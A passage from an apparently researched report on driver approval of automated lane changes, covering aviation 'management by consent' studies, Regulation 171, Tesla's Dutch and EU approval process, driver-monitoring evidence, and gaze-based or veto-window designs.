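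There is little evidence on repeated prompts in driving. In the Ulm experiment, drivers faced 12 uneventful questions before the dangerous one, and their wrong approvals suggest that approving may have become routine. But no comparison group met the oncoming car at the first question, so the short headway and the memory task could explain the errors just as well. In the Leeds experiment, drivers' response times did not change significantly over the 12 overtakings in each drive. A dozen repetitions in about an hour are also far fewer than the thousands of prompts a commuter might answer in a year.

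### Consent on the flight deck

Years earlier, aviation researchers had studied the same arrangement, called "management by consent", in which the automation proposes an action and may carry it out only when the pilot agrees. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested whether pilots notice when they should refuse. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that should have led them to object or intervene.

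The pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), a related conference paper, distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction itself is wrong or impossible, such as an order to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is acceptable, but the automation does less than the pilot expects, more than expected, or something different. Pilots were particularly poor at detecting implementation conflicts, and they were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

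Olson's (2001) review, *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why pilots miss extra actions by the automation. Pilots in highly automated cockpits have largely stopped scanning all their instruments and instead look at the readings that should confirm what they expect. If a pilot changes the landing runway, for instance, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits already entered for the approach. A pilot who does not expect the deletion has no reason to look for it. In one simulator study Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the display page with the information needed to spot an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered.

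Drivers can make the same kind of mistake when they approve a prompt in a car. The driver behind the lorry agrees to "overtake", expecting the car to move out one lane, but the car may also accelerate hard towards its set speed or wait for a different gap from the one the driver checked. Where one prompt covers several connected manoeuvres, the driver may have only the first in mind. In each case, the driver has approved the overtaking while knowing little about how the car will do it. Checking the traffic more before approving would not solve this problem, but a prompt that made the car's plan clearer might. Olson and Sarter attribute the pilots' mistakes to poor feedback from the system and difficulty predicting what it will do.

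Airline pilots are trained professionals and still missed conflicts, so ordinary drivers could well do worse. Drivers may have an easier task, though, because they can often see through the window what is wrong with a proposed manoeuvre, while the pilots had to find discrepancies between instructions, displays and the hidden workings of a flight computer. The effect of time pressure probably carries over best from flying to driving, since a driver has only seconds before the gap in traffic changes.

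### One unsafe proposal in 1,000

The value of asking drivers for approval depends on how many unsafe manoeuvres it stops. As an invented example, suppose one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe and drivers refuse half of the unsafe ones. Approval would then stop one unsafe manoeuvre in every 2,000 prompts.

At 20 prompts an hour, 2,000 prompts take 100 hours of assisted driving. If drivers glance at the display for one second each time, they spend about 33 minutes looking at prompts for each unsafe manoeuvre they stop. Drivers will also refuse some safe proposals because they are leaving at the next exit or do not feel like overtaking. If they refuse 5% of the safe proposals, the 2,000 prompts produce about 100 such refusals and only one refusal of an unsafe manoeuvre, so a manufacturer that counted only refusals would learn almost nothing about safety.

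The result changes a great deal with the two starting figures.

| Unsafe proposals | Share that drivers stop | Prompts for each unsafe manoeuvre stopped | Unsafe manoeuvres approved per 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 2,000 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 90 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 20,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 100,000 | 9 |

The two figures are probably linked, because drivers who rarely get a bad proposal check less. If a manufacturer improved its system tenfold, drivers' vigilance might drop from the level in the top row of the table to the level in the bottom row. Nine unsafe manoeuvres would then get through instead of 50, so the better system would still be safer. But the approval step would contribute very little to that safety, and drivers would answer 100,000 prompts for each unsafe manoeuvre they stopped.

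The comparison so far also overstates the benefit of approval, because it assumes that drivers would stop no unsafe manoeuvres without a prompt. If they cancelled or overrode 30% of the unsafe manoeuvres the system started by itself, approval would raise the share stopped by only 20 percentage points, or one extra unsafe manoeuvre stopped per 5,000 prompts. The system's own final check would also have caught some of these manoeuvres.

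Drivers and regulators can draw different conclusions from the same figures. In the original example, a driver who uses the system for 100 hours a year answers 2,000 prompts and prevents one unsafe manoeuvre, perhaps without realising it. If one in 100 of these unsafe manoeuvres would have ended in a crash, a driver would avoid one crash in a century, and the prompts would seem pointless to that driver. But a million such drivers would avoid 10,000 crashes a year.

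To replace the invented figures, researchers would need to measure several things on real roads:

- how many proposals are unsafe, judged from recordings and not by the system that made them
- what share of the unsafe ones drivers refuse or leave unanswered
- what share drivers stop when a similar car changes lanes without asking
- how many of the rest the car cancels by itself, and how many of those that go ahead end in a crash or a near miss
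- how all of these change between a driver's tenth prompt and their thousandth.

Researchers cannot easily get these numbers from a simulator. In the Ulm experiment one question in 13 was dangerous, and if only one in 1,000 were, most participants would finish without seeing a dangerous one. On the road, at the invented rate, researchers would need about 50,000 prompts, or 2,500 hours of driving, to observe 50 unsafe proposals. A hundred drivers could do that in 25 hours each, but each would answer only 500 prompts. To find out what happens by the thousandth prompt, researchers would have to follow each driver for at least 50 hours.

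## What replaces approval when the system starts the manoeuvre itself

When a car is allowed to change lanes without waiting for the driver's approval, driver monitoring has to replace that approval. Safety then depends on what the car's sensors can detect and on what the car does if the driver looks away halfway through the lane change.

### From the notice to the new lane

Under the 01 series of Regulation 171, the version in force, a system-initiated overtaking goes through these steps:

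1. The system announces the manoeuvre, at least three seconds ahead where possible, and the driver can reject it.
2. The system checks the driver, whose hands have to be on the wheel and who must have looked where the manoeuvre requires within an "adequate period" beforehand.
3. If the system detects that the driver is disengaged, it withholds the manoeuvre and the car stays in its lane.
4. Otherwise the indicator flashes, normally for at least three seconds, and the car crosses the line unless the driver overrides it.
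5. If the driver's attention lapses, the system has to give a warning once the driver has looked away for five seconds. The warnings become more insistent, and if the driver ignores them all, the system brings the car to a stop.

The second and third steps replace the driver's approval and take place before the car moves sideways. The five-second limit in the last step applies to assisted driving in general, so a lane change can be over before the system has to warn the driver.

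Suppose the car is doing 120 km/h, and the notice and the indicator come on together. The driver checks the mirror as required and then looks down at a phone. The driver's times in the table are invented, and the car's are the shortest the rules allow.

| Time since the notice | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Notice appears, indicator starts | Reads the notice |
| 1 s | Indicator flashing | Looks in the door mirror |
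| 2 s | Indicator flashing | Looks down at the phone |
| 3 s | May start to cross the line | Still looking down |
| About 6 s | In the new lane | Still looking down |
| 7 s | Must give the first warning | Looks up |

The car covers about 167 metres between the driver's last look and the warning, and it changes lanes while the driver is looking down. The draft amendment of May 2026 would also allow this. It prevents a start only when the driver has been disengaged for more than two seconds, and this driver has been looking down for only one second when the car begins to cross. A manufacturer can set stricter limits. A driver who has to confirm the lane change could also look away just after pressing the button.

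Regulation 171 only requires the manufacturer to describe how the car will respond if the driver looks away during a system-initiated manoeuvre. It does not prescribe one response, which makes sense because the safest action depends on the situation. If the driver looks away as the front tyre reaches the line, the car can stay in its lane. If it is already halfway across with another car close behind, turning back may be more dangerous than finishing. But this freedom also means that two approved cars can react quite differently to the same lapse.

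### Tesla's option of 2019

Tesla introduced an early form of this arrangement in April 2019, when it let American drivers switch off the confirmation step. The car then alerted the driver to the lane change with a chime, a vibration in the steering wheel or both, and carried it out. Drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, and the car checked this by measuring the small forces they applied to it. Tesla did not yet use the cabin camera to check where they were looking.

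The company said at the time that its own data showed comparable safety with and without the confirmation step, provided drivers used the system properly. Judging the value of approval requires this comparison, but a manufacturer's summary without the underlying crash figures is not enough evidence to draw a conclusion.

In May 2019 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, tried the new setting in a Model 3 on motorways in Connecticut. Its testers found the car much less competent at changing lanes than a human driver. They often had to intervene because it cut in front of other cars without leaving enough room, overtook where state law did not allow it and coped badly with cars approaching fast from behind. Jake Fisher, who led the organisation's car testing, compared using the system to supervising a child at the wheel for the first time and thought it was easier to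 drive oneself.

Switching off the prompt therefore saved the testers little work. They no longer had to push the stalk, but they had to anticipate an unreliable car and intervene quickly to stop a bad lane change, which they could previously have refused by doing nothing. Marieke Martens, who studies how people interact with automated vehicles at Eindhoven University of Technology, raised the same concern about the Dutch approval in Global Times' *The Netherlands becomes 1st European country approving Tesla's self-driving system* (2026). She said a system may prevent human errors but make new ones that people have to correct, which would add a task to driving.

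The Consumer Reports test recorded drivers' impressions and included no matched drives with the confirmation step on. It also used software that Tesla has since replaced. The test therefore shows how dropping approval can go wrong when a system is poor, but it is much weaker evidence about the cars now on European roads.

### The Dutch approval of April 2026

RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on 10 April 2026. Drivers in the Netherlands may take their hands off the wheel while the car changes lanes by itself, in towns as well as on motorways. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels organisation that campaigns for fewer road deaths, says in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* that this combination goes beyond both the 01 and 02 series. RDW could approve the system only through Article 39, the exemption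 for new technology in the EU's type-approval regulation.

The approval depends on monitoring the driver. According to RDW, the car's sensors monitor where the driver is looking and also check that the driver's hands are "available" to take control. When the system detects too little attention, it gives signals until the driver shows they are attentive. A persistently inattentive driver temporarily loses use of the system. Other hands-free systems already had approval for European motorways, including one from BMW that RDW says can be combined with an automated lane change. Tesla's system works on many more kinds of road than these.

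"Available" is a weaker condition than "on the wheel", and RDW's description does not define it. Six days after the approval, ETSC sent a letter, *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), asking whether one free hand is enough and how the system treats a driver holding a phone. It also asked for figures on how much hands-off driving slows drivers' reactions. These questions are sensible because a driver who objects to a lane change the car has chosen must first get a hand to the wheel or a foot to the brake.

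RDW described its evidence in June, after a debate in the Dutch parliament. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* lists more than 1,000 test runs by RDW, over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, and data from 1.8 million kilometres driven with the system in Europe. RDW compared test vehicles with the system to recent Teslas without it. It has not published the results in detail, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval.

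The comparison may overstate the system's safety if the test vehicles were driven by employees or trained testers, as is common before an approval. They probably supervised more carefully than a commuter will after six months. RDW's wording became more cautious between April, when it called the system safer than other driver assistance because of its strict monitoring, and June, when it called it "at least as safe".

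By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. That is only about 600 kilometres per car. RDW did not say which incidents count as relevant, and even if there were none of any kind, the distance is too short to show much about serious crashes. With no events in 24 million kilometres, the true rate could still be as high as one per 8 million kilometres (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Western European countries typically have a few road deaths per billion kilometres driven, so a system no safer than average would probably also have covered this distance without a death. RDW now requires monthly instead of yearly reports, which should give it better figures over time.

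A Belgian test was less reassuring. Sicurauto.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026) reports that the road-safety organisation Johanna.be tried the system in Brussels in July 2026, in zones with a 30 km/h limit. The car exceeded the limit on 16 of 29 stretches and tried to overtake cyclists in streets where they have priority. The attempted overtakings are more relevant here than the speeding because the system chose these manoeuvres, and a driver asked to confirm them could have refused. ETSC also cites a Dutch user's video of a car crossing a solid white line for no apparent reason. These examples do not show how often such errors occur.

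### Stricter monitoring in November 2026

RDW approved two sets of changes in November. The first, on 3 November, renamed Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to Tesla Assisted Driving, as RDW confirms on its website. It also reduced how far drivers can let the car exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, and the setting returns to zero each time the car starts, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026).

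The second update, approved on 16 November, changed the monitoring. IT之家's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制*, a Chinese news report on RDW's announcement, gives the main points:

- The system warns an inattentive driver earlier.
- If it detects inattention while it is carrying out a manoeuvre, it immediately records a full "strike" against the driver.
- When the system has set a maximum speed for the situation, the driver has to scroll a wheel on the steering wheel upwards to confirm a higher one.
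- Above 130 km/h, the driver's hands must be on the wheel.

RDW approved further measures against misuse but did not disclose details, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. RDW tested the changes on its track and on public roads and reported no unintended effects.

The strike addresses the gap in the five-second rule. Under that rule, the driver in the earlier example, who looked down at a phone one second before the car crossed the line, would get no warning until the lane change was over. If Tesla's system detects the lapse quickly, it gives the driver a strike at once. Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa* predicts that drivers will notice the difference most when the car is about to change lanes and there is little time to react.

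But a strike works mainly as a deterrent. If strikes count towards temporarily losing the system, drivers have a reason to watch the next lane change more closely. None of these accounts describes the car abandoning the lane change already under way. How short a glance triggers a strike also matters a great deal. A very strict setting could penalise a driver for a quick look at the instrument panel to see what the car is doing, and drivers might then learn to stare ahead instead of checking the traffic around them.

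The update also brings back a form of confirmation. The driver has to approve a higher maximum speed, but not lane changes, so the car may still overtake a lorry without approval. One possible reason is that drivers change the maximum speed far less often than the car changes lanes, so the extra step adds little work. Another is that governments had complained specifically about speeding.

In the United States, by contrast, Tesla has recently relaxed the reminders, according to UA.News. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders in November 2025 that the company would in effect soon allow drivers to text while using the system, which is illegal in 49 states. The cars in the two markets can have the same cabin camera, so software determines how strict the monitoring is. An authority has to approve changes to the monitoring in Europe, but in the United States the manufacturer can loosen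 it without approval. Drivers there who gave up the confirmation step because the monitoring was strict may later find that it no longer is.

### Twelve countries and a vote

Eleven other EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval by late November 2026: Belgium, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia. They do not all allow the system to be used in the same way. Italy recognised the approval on 19 November, but its transport ministry said drivers there must keep their hands on the wheel at all times, according to Sicurauto.it. A driver in Italy can therefore let the car start a lane change but must be holding the wheel when it does. The 01 series sets the same condition on motorways.

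Extending approval to the rest of the EU requires a vote by member states in a committee on motor vehicles. The European Commission put the matter on the agenda for 15 December 2026 "with possible vote", according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The twelve countries that already allow the system represent 28.6%. Adding Germany would bring the total to 47.1%, and adding France as well would bring it to 62.4%, so at least one more country would still have to agree.

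Germany supports EU-wide approval now that Tesla has reduced the speed margin. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* reports that France has said it will not authorise the system as it stands, and that Sweden's transport administration objected to any ability to exceed the speed limit. *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the Commission has confirmed Tesla must make further safety changes before it can get EU-wide approval. National recognition does not commit a country to vote in favour, as the Finnish transport agency has said publicly.

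If the countries vote against the system, the Netherlands has to withdraw its approval within six months. If they accept it, Article 40 of the same EU regulation obliges the Commission to seek a matching change to Regulation 171, so an exemption for one manufacturer could lead to general permission for hands-off driving combined with system-initiated manoeuvres in towns. ETSC's main complaint about the procedure is that this could happen even though the committee meets in private and RDW's test results are not public.

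### The European Transport Safety Council's case

ETSC's objections predate the Tesla approval. They appear most fully in *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, a briefing by the council's automation specialist, Mütze (2024). Mütze objects to manoeuvres that a system starts for the driver's comfort, but not to a car steering itself to the hard shoulder when the driver has collapsed.

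Mütze describes Level 2 assistance as a series of fixes, each of which creates the need for another. Regulators accept that the system cannot handle every situation because a driver is supervising it. But people are bad at watching a machine for long periods when it rarely fails, so the car needs a camera to watch the driver. The camera can detect where the driver is looking, but not whether the driver is thinking about the road. He argues that regulators should then ask whether keeping the driver responsible was sensible. His alternative is Level 3, in which the driver is not responsible for supervising the system while it is driving.

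Drivers supervise a system less closely when it works well, so better software does not solve the problem. Mütze discusses a study which concluded that Tesla drivers stayed attentive because they had to correct the system so often, but regulators could not require regular failures in order to keep drivers attentive.

He also considers it unfair to hold the driver responsible, because the system does most of the driving and leaves the driver with a difficult supervising job that driving lessons don't teach. Removing approval strengthens this objection. A driver who confirms an overtaking manoeuvre has at least agreed to it. If the system starts the manoeuvre itself and the car crosses a solid line, the driver is responsible for an offence they neither ordered nor accepted, except by failing to object within a few seconds.

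Defenders of the rules can rightly reply that the driver chose to switch the system on and can switch it off. But agreeing to use a system is not agreeing to everything it does, and under Regulation 171, accepting a navigation route does not count as approving every turn along it. A legislature could address the unfairness by making manufacturers responsible for manoeuvres their systems start, but the safety objection would remain because this would not make drivers more attentive.

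Much of ETSC's case applies to all Level 2 driving, not only to system-initiated manoeuvres, because a driver who confirms every lane change still has to supervise the long stretches in between. To show that dropping approval makes things worse, ETSC needs evidence that approving manoeuvres helps drivers stay attentive. The BMW simulator experiment provides a little evidence of this, since drivers who had to approve lane changes watched the road slightly more.

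The two sides also apply different standards of proof. UNECE (2024) requires that the assistance "shall not adversely impact road safety", and RDW's claim that Tesla's system is at least as safe as others fits that standard. ETSC wants evidence of a benefit beyond what emergency braking and other compulsory safety features already provide. Mütze wants governments to prohibit the new functions as a precaution until researchers agree that they are safe. According to ETSC, Britain and Japan have made the milder call for a pause in work on the rules while experience accumulates.

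### Continuous monitoring against occasional approval

The best argument for replacing approval with camera monitoring is that a camera checks the driver all the time, whereas approval tests attention only when there is a prompt. If there are 20 prompts an hour and the driver takes four seconds to answer each one, approval involves the driver for 80 seconds, or about 2% of the hour. During the other 98%, approval cannot detect that the driver is reading a message. RDW bases its safety claim on the "continuous and strict monitoring" of the driver.

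The argument is a good reason to monitor the driver, but not to remove approval. A car can have both, and the 01 series already requires a driver who confirms a manoeuvre to have looked where required. Once a car has the camera for monitoring, a regulator has to ask what approval adds.

Approval mainly adds protection against mistakes by the camera that monitors the driver. If the system wrongly judges a driver to be attentive, a car that requires approval will stay in its lane when the driver does not respond, while a car that doesn't require it will change lanes anyway. This protection is incomplete, since some drivers approve out of habit. It is most useful when the driver is facing the road but has not taken in what the car is about to do, because gaze monitoring is weakest then and a prompt at least requires a response.

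Tesla's figures for North America illustrate the limits of this substitute for approval. Roughly 3 million of the lane changes Tesla counted came within seven seconds of a request to look at the road. Many of these drivers had probably looked up again before the car moved, as intended. But a driver who has just looked up may need several seconds to work out where the surrounding cars are, and the figures do not include how many drivers had that time.

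### Eyes on the road, hands off the wheel

A 2018 experiment strongly supports ETSC's claim that looking is not the same as paying attention. Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people drive on a test track for about half an hour with a system that steered and controlled speed almost perfectly. Reminders kept their eyes on the road. Then a stationary car or a large bag appeared in their path, and the system did not avoid it. Although the drivers knew they were responsible, 21 of them (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Many expected the car to deal with it.

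A camera that checks gaze would have passed all 21 drivers. The result does not show that asking for approval would have helped them, because the car was staying in its lane and there was no manoeuvre to approve. The Ulm experiment on overtaking suggests that approval has the same weakness, since most drivers looked ahead and still approved an unsafe manoeuvre. Gaze checks and approval can both fail when a driver looks at a hazard but misjudges it or trusts the system to deal with it.

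Holding the wheel whenever assistance is on, as ETSC wants drivers to do, may help less than the council expects. In Victor's experiment, some drivers had to hold the wheel and others did not. A later analysis by Linda Pipkorn and colleagues (2021) found no clear difference in how the two groups responded. One test-track experiment cannot rule out a benefit, particularly in a lane change where the driver has to react within a second. But the result does suggest that drivers' expectation that the system will cope is a bigger problem than where they keep their hands.

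In studies of everyday driving, drivers paid less attention as they gained experience with assistance. Mütze reports that Dunn and colleagues (2021) found that drivers with previous experience of assistance were almost twice as likely to be distracted with it on as when driving manually. Reagan and colleagues (2021) found that the longer drivers had used a system, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone. The systems studied had weaker monitoring than Regulation 171 requires, so stricter camera monitoring may reduce the problem.

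How well attention warnings work depends on how drivers adapt. In a 2024 study by IIHS, the American insurers' institute, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month and learned how quickly they had to respond to stop the reminders from escalating, after which they could go back to what they had been doing. Those reminders relied on the steering wheel. Nudging the wheel is easier than satisfying a camera with a glance, but drivers have also found ways to deceive cameras, as Sicurauto.it notes in its summary of ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Answering a warning can become as automatic as approving a prompt. An immediate strike during a manoeuvre is harder to get used to, because the driver cannot cancel it by looking up.

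### What crash reports record

No published crash data isolate manoeuvres that a system started by itself. The reports that American manufacturers must file can show that the car was changing lanes, but the standard form does not record whether the driver commanded the lane change, confirmed it or was only notified. Even if it did, calculating a crash rate would also require the number of lane changes of each kind.

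The closest evidence on manoeuvres that the system starts itself comes from an investigation that NHTSA, the American safety agency, opened in October 2025. It covers almost 3 million Teslas and followed more than 50 reports of cars breaking traffic laws with the system on. The alleged violations include errors in manoeuvres that the software chose, some at red lights and others involving cars entering lanes meant for oncoming traffic. NHTSA is also examining whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. But the reports come partly from complaints, which people make when something goes wrong, and RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, considers the European software too different for a direct comparison.

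The best-documented crashes with hands-free assistance are two fatal ones from 2024, in which cars using Ford's BlueCruise ran into stationary vehicles. The US National Transportation Safety Board finished its inquiry into them in March 2026 and found that the drivers' overreliance on the system had contributed, according to ETSC's letter to RDW. This supports ETSC's view of supervision in general, but neither crash involved a lane change, and a prompt to confirm one would not have warned either driver of the stationary vehicle ahead.

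Better data may come from the UN rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the 02 series requires manufacturers to report safety-critical occurrences and to collect specified data for regular reports. In December 2025 the Commission's Joint Research Centre submitted a more precise proposal, listed among the working papers on UNECE's regulation, that manufacturers report system-initiated manoeuvres carried out while the driver was disengaged. This count would measure how often the substitute for approval fails in its main task, and authorities would not have to wait for enough crashes to compare.

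## Designs that ask less of the driver

A car can let the driver approve or refuse lane changes without requiring a button press for each one. The manufacturer can design it to treat a glance at the mirror as approval, or to announce a manoeuvre and proceed unless the driver objects. The car can also delay prompts until traffic is calmer, or let the driver approve a whole class of manoeuvres in advance. These designs differ most in what the car does when the driver isn't paying attention.

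### A glance at the mirror as approval

BMW already sells cars that let the driver approve an automated lane change with a glance. On a motorway, the system proposes the change, the driver looks into the door mirror on that side, and the software carries it out. BMW tells British customers to confirm by checking in the mirror that the lane change is safe. Drivers should look there anyway, so in principle approval requires no extra hand movement or search for a button.

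The electric iX3 is approved under Regulation 171, according to BMW Group's *Smart, safe, symbiotic*. At least one authority has therefore accepted a glance as confirmation, even when the driver's hands are off the wheel at up to 130 km/h. When route guidance is on, the system also proposes lane changes for motorway junctions and exits.

BMWBLOG, a website about the brand, tried the iX3 in Spain and describes two other ways to start a lane change. The driver can push the indicator stalk as usual, or nudge the steering wheel by a few millimetres while checking the mirror. A chime confirms the manoeuvre.

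Customers have driven more than 200 million kilometres hands-free with BMW's motorway system, according to BMW Group's *BMW Highway Assistant* (2026). This distance shows how much the system has been used but doesn't measure its safety. To judge how well a glance works as a form of approval, an authority would need to know how often the camera misread one and what happened afterwards.

### Testing the check and the approval together

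*Shift the gaze*, a preprint by Illgner, Miličić and Baumann from Ulm University and BMW, tests a similar idea for town driving. In a simulator, 124 BMW employees who did not develop automated functions drove a commute of about 50 minutes with a Level 2 system. The car needed their approval at give-way signs, at roundabouts and after stopping at a red light.

Some drivers approved by pressing the accelerator or a button on the steering wheel. For the others, the car set off once they had looked in the required directions and the way seemed clear. An experimenter watched these drivers and triggered the manoeuvres, so the study did not test gaze-tracking software. In both groups, the car stopped at the line if the driver did nothing.

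The researchers examined whether drivers' gaze shows when they intend to go. In manual driving, people check the crossing traffic and then look where they are heading at about the moment they accelerate. The 54 drivers with eye tracking did the same under Level 2, whether or not they had to press a control. Within a second of the approval, 96.7% of those who could approve by looking alone had looked along the planned path for at least a fifth of a second, compared with 76.2% of those who pressed a control. Only 51 drivers had usable data for this comparison, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

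Twice, the car set off for drivers in the gaze group although another vehicle had priority, and all of them intervened in time. In eye recordings from one of these wrong starts, at a roundabout, the share of drivers looking along the planned path fell by about 6.6 percentage points per second, whereas it rose by about 6.5 points per second when drivers wanted to go. Illgner and colleagues conclude that this shift can distinguish drivers who intend to proceed from those who do not.

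The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the two trends suggest. Averaged over the whole period, drivers looked along the path for almost the same share of the time in both cases (57.7% and 55.3%), so a camera would have to detect whether that share was rising or falling. The period also ran from four seconds before the car set off to four seconds after. Some drivers may have looked towards the other vehicle because their own car had started to move, and a system that needs approval before starting cannot use those later glances. The researchers have not yet built a car that sets off in response to the gaze shift.

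Drivers reported about the same mental effort whether they approved a manoeuvre by pressing a control or just by looking. They accepted both systems equally well but found the gaze-based one somewhat more stimulating and enjoyable. A single question after a long drive is a crude measure of the effort involved in a few short approvals, but the result does not support the idea that removing the press makes supervision feel easier.

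### Glances misread as consent

Drivers look in the mirror to decide whether to change lanes, but the car treats that look as approval. A driver who looks and sees a motorcycle approaching fast has therefore already approved the manoeuvre. The wording of the prompt can make this worse. According to 42HOW's *Is BMW's Lane-Changing Tech Revolutionary?*, when BMW introduced the feature in China in 2023, the instrument panel asked drivers to check the traffic in order to move to a faster lane. Drivers who checked the mirror as asked also approved the lane change.

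Two safeguards limit the risk from a misread glance. The car treats a glance as an answer only when it has proposed a manoeuvre, and it still checks the lane with its own sensors. A misread glance is therefore most dangerous when the driver has noticed something the sensors have not detected, such as a fast car beyond their range.

BMW also seems to require more than a glance in at least one model. The reviewer in Tom's Guide's *I just test drove the 2026 BMW iX* found that looking at the mirror without moving his head did nothing. He had to turn his head and hold it there for about 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h covers about 54 metres. This lets a driver make a quick check without approving the manoeuvre, but it also makes approval a separate gesture from the check.

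How long a driver looks is also a doubtful sign of consent, because people look longer when they are unsure. In the Leeds study of dashboard displays, drivers spent a larger share of their time looking towards the mirror and the overtaking lane when another vehicle was close. A system that requires a minimum look time could therefore reject confident checks and accept worried ones.

The reviewer still preferred BMW's design to General Motors' Super Cruise, which had changed lanes by itself in front of cars he could see approaching fast from far back. With the BMW, he could stay in his lane by keeping his head still. This is one person's impression after a day's driving, but being able to decline a lane change is a real advantage over a system that makes one without the driver's approval.

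A less obvious weakness of approval by glance is that the car uses the same camera to judge both whether the driver is attentive and whether the driver agrees. A driver who turns to look at a building beside the road may therefore seem both attentive and willing. A button provides a second signal that a camera error doesn't affect. BMW's option of a slight nudge on the wheel together with the mirror check also provides a second signal, with very little effort from the driver, and seems the better design for motorways.

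The gaze shift that Illgner and colleagues propose would separate the check from the approval, because the driver would first look for traffic and then approve the manoeuvre by looking where the car is to go. It suits a roundabout better than a motorway, where drivers look straight ahead most of the time. Fifty metres ahead, the middle of the next lane is about 4 degrees to one side of the middle of the driver's own lane, which is less than the eye tracker's typical error of 5 degrees in the experiment.

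### What silence means in a veto window

During a veto window, the car will make the announced lane change unless the driver cancels it. A driver may do nothing because they agree, because they are still checking the mirrors, or because they never noticed the announcement. The car cannot distinguish these cases from the lack of a response, so it changes lanes in all three.

In *Design characteristics of a workload manager to aid drivers in safety-critical situations*, Teh, Jamson and Carsten (2018) had drivers answer short dashboard messages while other vehicles cut in front of them. Each message stayed on the display for 2.5 seconds, slightly less than the three seconds' notice in the UN rules. When the messages continued through a cut-in, drivers missed or wrongly answered 16.4% of them. In a veto window, each missed message would have counted as consent. Because the figure includes wrong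 answers and comes from people driving by hand, it suggests that drivers can miss announcements at busy moments but does not show how often they would miss them before assisted lane changes.

The required length of the window is based on the times assumed earlier for approval, which were 1.5 seconds to notice the message, 2 seconds to check and 0.5 seconds to press a control. The last column of the table again assumes that a car in the overtaking lane is approaching at 50 km/h faster than the driver's car.

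| Window | Who has time to check and object | Distance the approaching car gains |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | Not even the attentive driver, who finishes checking after 3.5 s | 42 m |
| 4 s | A driver who is watching the road when the announcement comes | 56 m |
| 7.5 s | A driver who notices only after looking away for 5 s | 104 m |

On these assumptions, three seconds is too short for a real check, because the car may begin to cross the line before the driver has finished looking. An attentive driver would need at least four seconds. A window of 7.5 seconds would give most inattentive drivers a chance to check, but the gap would have to be about 178 metres at the announcement to leave the 74-metre minimum at the end. A longer window would not help a driver who doesn't notice the announcement.

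Manufacturers could avoid this trade-off by starting the countdown only when the camera detects that the driver has looked at the announcement or the mirror. If the driver did not look within a few seconds, the system would cancel the lane change. Silence would then count as consent only if the driver had looked. This is still weaker than approval, because a driver can look towards the mirror without having understood the announcement.

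Drivers also need an easy way to object. In most cars, braking switches the assistance off, even when the driver only touches the pedal as a precaution. Illgner and colleagues compared this with a system that stayed on when drivers braked. Among drivers who approved manoeuvres by gaze, those who could brake without losing the assistance braked in 24.6% of potentially hazardous situations, such as passing pedestrians who stood beside a crossing. Those who lost the assistance when they braked did so in 12.9%. The preprint suggests that keeping the assistance on particularly benefits the gaze-based system, but the direct test of that claim was not significant (p = 0.31), so drivers who approve with a button may benefit just as much.

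The iX3 already has such a brake. According to BMWBLOG, light pressure slows the car and leaves the assistance on, while a firm press switches it off. But light braking is an ambiguous veto, because a driver may brake when the car is too close to the lorry and still want to overtake it. A separate cancel button would be clearer, as would pushing the indicator stalk the other way.

### Holding prompts back in busy traffic

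A manufacturer can still require the driver to approve each lane change but time the prompt better. Software called a workload manager holds back non-urgent messages while the driver is busy with traffic, so the prompt appears when the driver has more attention to spare.

Teh and colleagues tested such a manager in the University of Leeds simulator. Forty-four drivers, 26 aged 25 to 49 and 18 aged 60 to 72, kept to the middle lane of a motorway at 65 mph (about 105 km/h). Occasionally, a vehicle pulled in about five metres ahead. Messages about things such as low coolant or heavy traffic appeared on the instrument panel with a beep, and drivers had to say aloud whether each one concerned the car itself.

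Each driver did one 35-minute drive without the manager and one with it. The manager delayed messages around a close cut-in by 12 or 21 seconds. These delays were based on an earlier study of how long drivers' workload takes to settle. Some series of messages had begun before the vehicle pulled in, and others were due to begin at that moment.

| Measure | No delay | Messages delayed |
|---|---|---|
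| Time to brake, messages already running | 1.92 s | 1.71 s |
| Collisions, messages already running | 26 | 2 |
| Collisions, messages due at the cut-in | 15 | 0 |
| Missed or wrong answers, messages already running | 16.4% | 1.6% |
| Workload from 1 to 10, messages due at the cut-in | 5.7 | 4.4 (12 s), 3.9 (21 s) |

The paper reports a gain in braking time of 263 milliseconds, but its averages differ by 203. There were too few collisions for a statistical test, and younger drivers had most of those without the manager. The two delays did not differ significantly in their effect on workload, so most of the benefit came within 12 seconds.

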